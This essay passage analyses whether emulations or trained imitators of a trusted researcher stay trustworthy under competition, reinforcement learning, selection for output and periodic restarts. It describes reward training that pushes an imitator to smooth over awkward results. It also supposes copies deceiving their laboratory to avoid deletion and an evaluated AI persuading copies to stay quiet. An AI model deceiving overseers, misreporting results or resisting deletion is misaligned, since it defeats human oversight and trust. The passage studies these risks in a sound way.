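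Competition could push even a cautious laboratory to alter its copy. Shulman imagines an unregulated market in which owners keep making copies until an emulation's wages barely cover the cost of its hardware. A modestly more productive line of copies could then outbid the others for computers, and the losers couldn't afford to keep running. Everyone might have to adopt an alteration that raised output, even if it risked insanity or changed values. Governments could forbid such alterations, but Shulman expects countries with strict rules to come under pressure from countries without them.

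Each alteration could look reasonable to the people making it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each one raises the copy's output by 20% and has a 2% chance of damaging its values without anyone noticing. After ten alterations, the copy produces 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as much as before, and the chance that its values are undamaged is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A laboratory that declined all ten would keep its copy of Hannah unaltered but produce about a sixth as much as a rival that made them.

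Hanson doubts that modifying copies will bring much gain. He assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood to reorganise usefully, so engineers would have only a limited set of small adjustments. According to *Variations*, they would find many of these in an initial burst of exploration, and later ones might add little. If he is right, competition would stop pushing copies away from their originals fairly soon. But the drug studies suggest that a small adjustment to a brain can have a large effect on conduct, so a limited number of adjustments might still be enough to remove the laboratory's reasons for trust.

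The laboratory could also make the emulation more productive without changing its brain. Wyeth suggests in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that an emulation should be able to write software tools for itself without losing its alignment, as long as the tools are ordinary programs that work for reasons it understands. Better statistical software, for example, would not make Hannah a different person. But Wyeth doubts that such tools would be enough to keep up with other kinds of AI.

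### Rewarding an imitator for results

Developers can alter imitators with much less effort. After training a model to predict Hannah's words, they can continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and those that earn a high reward become more likely. The reward might depend on whether an experiment works or whether reviewers like the report. Imitation training at least compares the model's predictions with Hannah's words, whereas reinforcement learning treats a response she would never have given the same as any other that earns the same reward.

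As Cohen, Hutter and colleagues warned, a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model may not prevent this. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the imitator originally gave to response y, R(y) the reward for it, and β the weight of the penalty. In the standard version, the probabilities that give the best balance of reward and penalty are

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

When one response earns a reward 1 higher than another, training therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(1/β). Suppose, using invented numbers, that the imitator starts out like Hannah, reporting an awkward result 95% of the time and smoothing it over 5% of the time. Smoothing it over earns 1 more because reviewers prefer a tidy report. The best policy then smooths it over 12.5% of the time if β is 1, and 74% of the time if β is 0.25. This can happen without anyone wanting a dishonest imitator, as long as the laboratory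 rewards something that tidy reports have more of.

While she is alive, Hannah could give the rewards herself. Training would then push the imitator towards work that she approves of, which is better than work that strangers like. But the imitator could earn her approval without resembling her. She might give a high mark to a clever argument that she would never have made, and fail to see that it is wrong.

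The competitive pressure that Shulman expected among emulations already applies to trained imitation. Wyeth says that pure imitation carries a significant "alignment tax", because for the same computing power it will probably yield less capable systems than the usual combination of a huge general model and reinforcement learning. A laboratory with a deadline would find it hard to stick to pure imitation.

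### Picking the best of many versions

Selecting among copies is useful only if they differ. If the laboratory starts a thousand identical emulations and gives them the same inputs and the same random numbers, they will all write the same report, so choosing among them changes nothing. Copies become different when they have different experiences or when engineers alter them. According to Hanson, employers would want workers whose productivity varies very little but trainees whose productivity varies a lot, because they could copy the best trainee as often as they liked.

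How selecting for output affects trust depends on how output and trustworthiness vary together. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 variants of Hannah and picks the one with the highest output. Assume that both traits follow the bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the average variant. If Φ(z) is the chance that a variant's output is below z, the chance that all 1,000 fall below z is Φ(z)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is one half when Φ(z) is 0.99931, or z = 3.2, so the selected variant has an even chance of being more than 3.2 standard deviations above average in output. Its expected output is slightly higher, at 3.24 standard deviations above average.

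If the correlation between the two qualities is ρ, variants with output z have an average trustworthiness of ρz. A correlation of −0.2 is too weak to notice by looking at a few variants, but it would put the winner's trustworthiness on average 0.2 × 3.24, or about 0.65, standard deviations below the average variant's. The last column of the table shows the chance that it is at least two standard deviations below.

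| Number of variants | Winner's average output | Winner's average trustworthiness | Chance of being 2 or more below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.31 | 4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.50 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −0.65 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | −0.97 | 15% |

One round of selection does moderate harm, but the losses add up if the laboratory repeats it. Suppose it makes 1,000 altered copies of the winner, with the same spread and correlation as before, and picks the most productive again. After five rounds, the average loss is 3.2 standard deviations, and only about 6 in 10,000 of the original variants would be less trustworthy than a copy with that loss. A copied emulation inherits everything from its parent, including whatever made the parent less trustworthy. In animal breeding, part of each round's gain is lost because offspring inherit only some of what made their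 parents stand out.

Nobody knows the real correlation. Hanson expects the most productive emulations to be unusually conscientious and agreeable, which suggests it could be positive. With ρ at +0.2, the same selection would make the winner more trustworthy by the same amount. But the laboratory would select on measured output, and a variant that stops rechecking its results will finish more reports. If its mistakes come to light only years later, or never, skipping the checks will look like productivity. So good character could correlate positively with real productivity but negatively with measured output.

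The laboratory could also select for trustworthiness, perhaps by keeping the 50 most productive variants and then choosing the one that does best on a test of honesty. In the example, the 50 would be about 0.41 standard deviations below average in trustworthiness, and the best of them would score about 2.25 standard deviations above the group's average on the test. A correlation of about 0.18 between the test and real trustworthiness would be just enough to make up the loss, and a correlation of 0.5 would leave the chosen variant about 0.7 standard deviations above average. The laboratory would have to establish the correlation for unsupervised work, where it has the least evidence.

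A milder kind of selection needs only one emulation. Shulman points out that people's productivity varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction. The laboratory could save the emulation's state regularly and start every new task from the state in which it worked best. Hannah has been in such states herself, so this doesn't take the copy far from her. But she may also have the fewest doubts when she is writing fastest.

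### Restarting from a saved state

Shulman also proposes restarting copies as a remedy for drift in their values. The laboratory would start identical copies from a stored snapshot, or saved state, and examine them exhaustively through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. If the state passes, copies of it would work for a short time, and fresh copies would replace them before their values could change. Shulman had in mind a group of emulations that would accept deletion for the sake of shared aims, which he called a superorganism.

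Hannah's laboratory could run an emulation at five times human speed for a year, but restart it from the saved copy after each subjective week. Premise 4 would then have to cover only a week of unusual work instead of five years. Restarting also improves the tests. A restored copy doesn't remember the previous test, so the laboratory can stage the same temptation a thousand times with small changes and see which versions, if any, the copy gives in to. Hanson adds that emulations which sometimes face simulations they can't recognise would behave especially loyally in any strange situation, in case it was a simulation. That would make their conduct more dependable, although for a different reason from the one that made people trust Hannah.

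A state that has been tested a thousand times can still have weaknesses, and identical copies share them. If an AI system under evaluation found an argument that persuaded one copy to keep quiet, the same argument would probably persuade the next copy. With a human staff, the system would have to persuade each person separately.

The greater drawback of restarting a copy is that it discards learning along with drift. Hanson describes short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, that start work in the morning and end or retire by evening. He estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their tasks. Spurs would suit an hour of checking references, but the laboratory needs a researcher who realises in the sixth month that the early experiments measured the wrong thing.

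Each copy could leave notes for the next. An emulation with accurate update rules would learn from them as Hannah learns from her old notebooks, but it would spend part of its short life reading, and it would miss whatever its predecessor had learned but couldn't put into words. Notes can also pass on drift. If one copy talks itself into a bad argument and writes it down, the next copy will read that argument in a style it trusts.

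The laboratory could instead save a new state whenever the emulation has learned something valuable, as Shulman suggests for tasks that need preparation. Unlike a state that never learns, each new state would need testing, because its values may have changed since the original tests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each month of learning has a 1% chance of damaging the copy's values, and that testing detects half of the damaged states. The laboratory goes back to the previous state whenever it detects damage. After 24 monthly updates, the chance of undetected damage is about 11%, compared with 21% without any testing.

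In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that he thinks Shulman pictures a mind's values as something like a small file, which engineers could keep fixed while the rest of the mind learns. To Hanson, it is far from obvious that values can be separated like this. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. This seems the most important disagreement for Hannah's laboratory. Engineers could let her emulation learn for years and restore her values every night if those values were in a separate file. But if her sense of what matters in an experiment is part of what she knows about experiments, they would have to choose how much of both to keep.

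*Shulman On Superorgs* makes two further objections. The first is that relying on brief copies of a single version would greatly reduce innovation, because copies that adapt to different tasks may have no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The best all-rounder could be much worse at each task than the copy that had specialised in it. Hanson's second objection is that evolution and culture have long shaped people to be loyal members of teams, so pushing a mind further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. If so, a laboratory that selected hard for loyalty might lose some of the independence that makes Hannah good at finding flaws.

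Shulman's scheme also depends on the copies' consent. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. Hannah might regard deletion at the end of the week as forgetting a week or as death. If she regards it as death, every copy will have a strong reason to deceive the laboratory by Friday, and nothing in her record shows what she does when being honest would mean dying. The laboratory should ask her about this before the scan, though she would be predicting her response to a situation she has never been in.

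### Changes that Hannah might endorse

People don't usually regard every change in themselves as damage, but restarting an emulation erases all its later changes. Wright and colleagues suggest that people who improve themselves may not even think of it as a change in personality, because they feel they have uncovered the person they were always capable of being. Hannah at 60 might think she was too quick to forgive sloppy work at 40, and be glad she changed. A laboratory that restarted an emulation of her at 40 every week would prevent it from changing in the same way.

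Whether this is a loss depends on what her colleagues trust. If they trust her current values, they should want to keep those. But if they trust how she revises her views when she learns something, a copy that can't revise them lacks the quality they admire. Most would probably say they trust both, and in ordinary life they don't have to choose, because she changes slowly and in front of them.

The emulation's own approval of how it had changed would be weak evidence, because a copy that had gradually become dishonest would presumably approve of its new values too. Hannah's approval before the scan would be better evidence. She could say which kinds of change she would welcome, but she couldn't foresee what several more decades would teach her.

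The laboratory could also start a fresh copy from the saved original state and let the older copy explain to it how its values had changed and why. Hanson describes a sealed "safe" for this kind of conversation, in which two short-lived copies talk and only a single yes or no comes out. One emulation can use it to show another that they would agree if they had the same information. The laboratory would learn whether the Hannah it had tested accepts what she has become, but nothing else the copies said could reach the staff and influence them.

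A no would be a good reason to stop and investigate, but a yes would be weaker evidence, because the older copy might have had many subjective years to improve its arguments and would know better than anybody which ones Hannah finds hard to resist.
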